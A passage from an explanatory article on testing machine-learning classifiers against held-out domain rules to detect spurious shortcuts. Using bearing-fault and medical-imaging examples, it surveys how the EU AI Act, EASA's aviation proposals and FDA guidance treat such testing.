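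To keep testing the classifier, engineers need to store its original outputs and count the corrections. They can use that count to calculate the classifier's violation rate in use, and they can check whether corrections are more frequent when cars have stopped ahead. If they retrain the classifier on the flagged cases, the rule is no longer held out.

Enforcing a rule can still make a system safer. For example, a rule can prevent a car's system from outputting contradictory signals that could make the car behave dangerously. The protection depends on which errors the rule can correct. Suppose the factory's system reports an outer-race fault only when the envelope spectrum shows strikes at the outer-race frequency. This rule blocks false alarms from healthy machines at high load, but it can't recover the faults that the classifier misses at low load. The engineers could add a rule that raises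 an alarm whenever such strikes are visible, but then the rule, not the classifier, would be detecting those faults.

An enforced rule can also suppress correct answers. In Decker and colleagues' experiment on real bearing damage, the simple envelope rule detected 75% of the damaged recordings at the original speed, and the convolutional network detected 96%. A system that reported a fault only when both agreed would have detected at most 75%.

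### What European law requires

The main duties on testing, data and robustness in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. None of these duties explicitly requires a test against a held-out domain rule, but such a test could help a provider (the company responsible for the system) show that it has met them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those in the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

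Whether these requirements cover a bearing classifier depends partly on its purpose. Under the same regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A classifier sold to stop machines before a bearing fails dangerously would probably qualify, but the same classifier sold only to make maintenance more efficient might not, even if it relied on the same shortcut.

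*Article 9* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. A violation rate with a limit set in advance would fit this description well, but the article doesn't name any metrics, so a provider could also propose ordinary accuracy. Providers must also identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Confounds that researchers have already found in similar data, such as the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, are arguably foreseeable.

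The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to state what their data are supposed to measure, look for biases likely to affect health and safety, and identify gaps in the data. A spurious correlation that makes a classifier miss dangerous faults could count as such a bias, but the article doesn't mention confounds. The EU AI Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system, a definition that Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* inserts into the article. The definition doesn't specify whether recordings of one bearing, or images of one patient, may appear in both the training and testing data.

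The robustness duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the closest match to a rule test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They equate this with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working when data change for reasons other than an attack. One of their examples is a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. A classifier that relies on traces of the old machine could then fail.

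Researchers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy on the original data with accuracy on changed data. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model may look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another. For example, suppose the engineers test the classifier that misses 5% of faults at high load and 40% at low load. They use 1,000 recordings at each load, 100 of them faulty, and the classifier labels every healthy one correctly. Its overall accuracy is 99.5% at high load and 96% at low load, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. The share of faults it detects falls from 95% to 60%, a drop of 35 points.

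The Act leaves such choices to technical standards. A provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so a standard that included rule tests would give providers a strong reason to run them. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish their work by 30 April 2025. The 2026 regulation cites delays in preparing the standards as one reason complying with the Act had become harder than expected.

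Article 15 also affects systems that enforce rules as they run. It allows providers to achieve robustness partly through backup systems, which could include a check that blocks contradictory outputs. But Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component separately before combining the results. On this reading, a provider would have to test the classifier's original outputs as well as show that the corrected outputs obey a rule.

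### Aviation rules in preparation

The Act's requirements will apply to aviation through separate rules. Under the 2026 regulation, lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they adopt rules on AI safety components in aircraft and related systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people and AI that works with people in a team. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

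EASA's approach centres on learning assurance, which the *MLEAP Final Report* describes as an adaptation of development assurance to systems that learn from data. In development assurance, aviation manufacturers set requirements for each stage of a design and document how they checked them. Learning assurance sets objectives for each development step, and a domain rule could serve as one of the requirements. For a classifier that monitors an aircraft engine, for instance, the manufacturer could require that a brief change of thrust must not change the diagnosis. The manufacturer would still need to keep the rule out of training for the check to provide independent evidence about shortcuts.

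### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses confounds more directly. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI. The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's B-list, its lower-priority list of planned guidance.

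In the draft, the FDA gives two examples of confounding: all the patients with a disease may have been imaged with the same instrument, or photographs of melanoma may include a ruler. It warns that spurious correlations may be particularly hard to identify if the validation data contain the same confounders. The FDA uses "validation" to mean the final evaluation of a device for its intended use, whereas machine-learning researchers often use the word for tuning.

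The FDA's advice on test data is also more specific than the Act's. It advises manufacturers to keep test data away from the developers, which helps prevent the wear described above, and generally to collect those data at different clinical sites from the development data. It also asks them to analyse performance in subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, disease severity and imaging equipment. This resembles the stratified tests in medical research, although the FDA's purpose is to check whether the data represent the intended patients.

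The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three sites may provide a reasonable range of patients, but they are weak evidence about confounds that differ between hospitals. If a classifier works at three randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%.

Testing more patients at the three hospitals would not lower this limit. A rule test could help by targeting a known difference between hospitals. For example, researchers could image the same patients on two scanners within an hour and check that the diagnosis stays the same.

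The FDA does not ask for tests of this kind in the data management section of its draft. Elsewhere in the draft, it observes that models may rely on correlations that don't correspond to any biologically plausible mechanism, but it gives this as a reason for manufacturers to be open about how a device works. A manufacturer could still submit the results of a rule test as additional evidence.

A rule test of one classifier doesn't carry over to a retrained version, because two versions trained on the same data can rely on different cues, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can seek approval in advance for planned changes to an AI device and, once approved, make them without a new submission. The manufacturer could write the rule, its violation limit and a supply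 of new patients into its change control plan, and repeat the test before each update.
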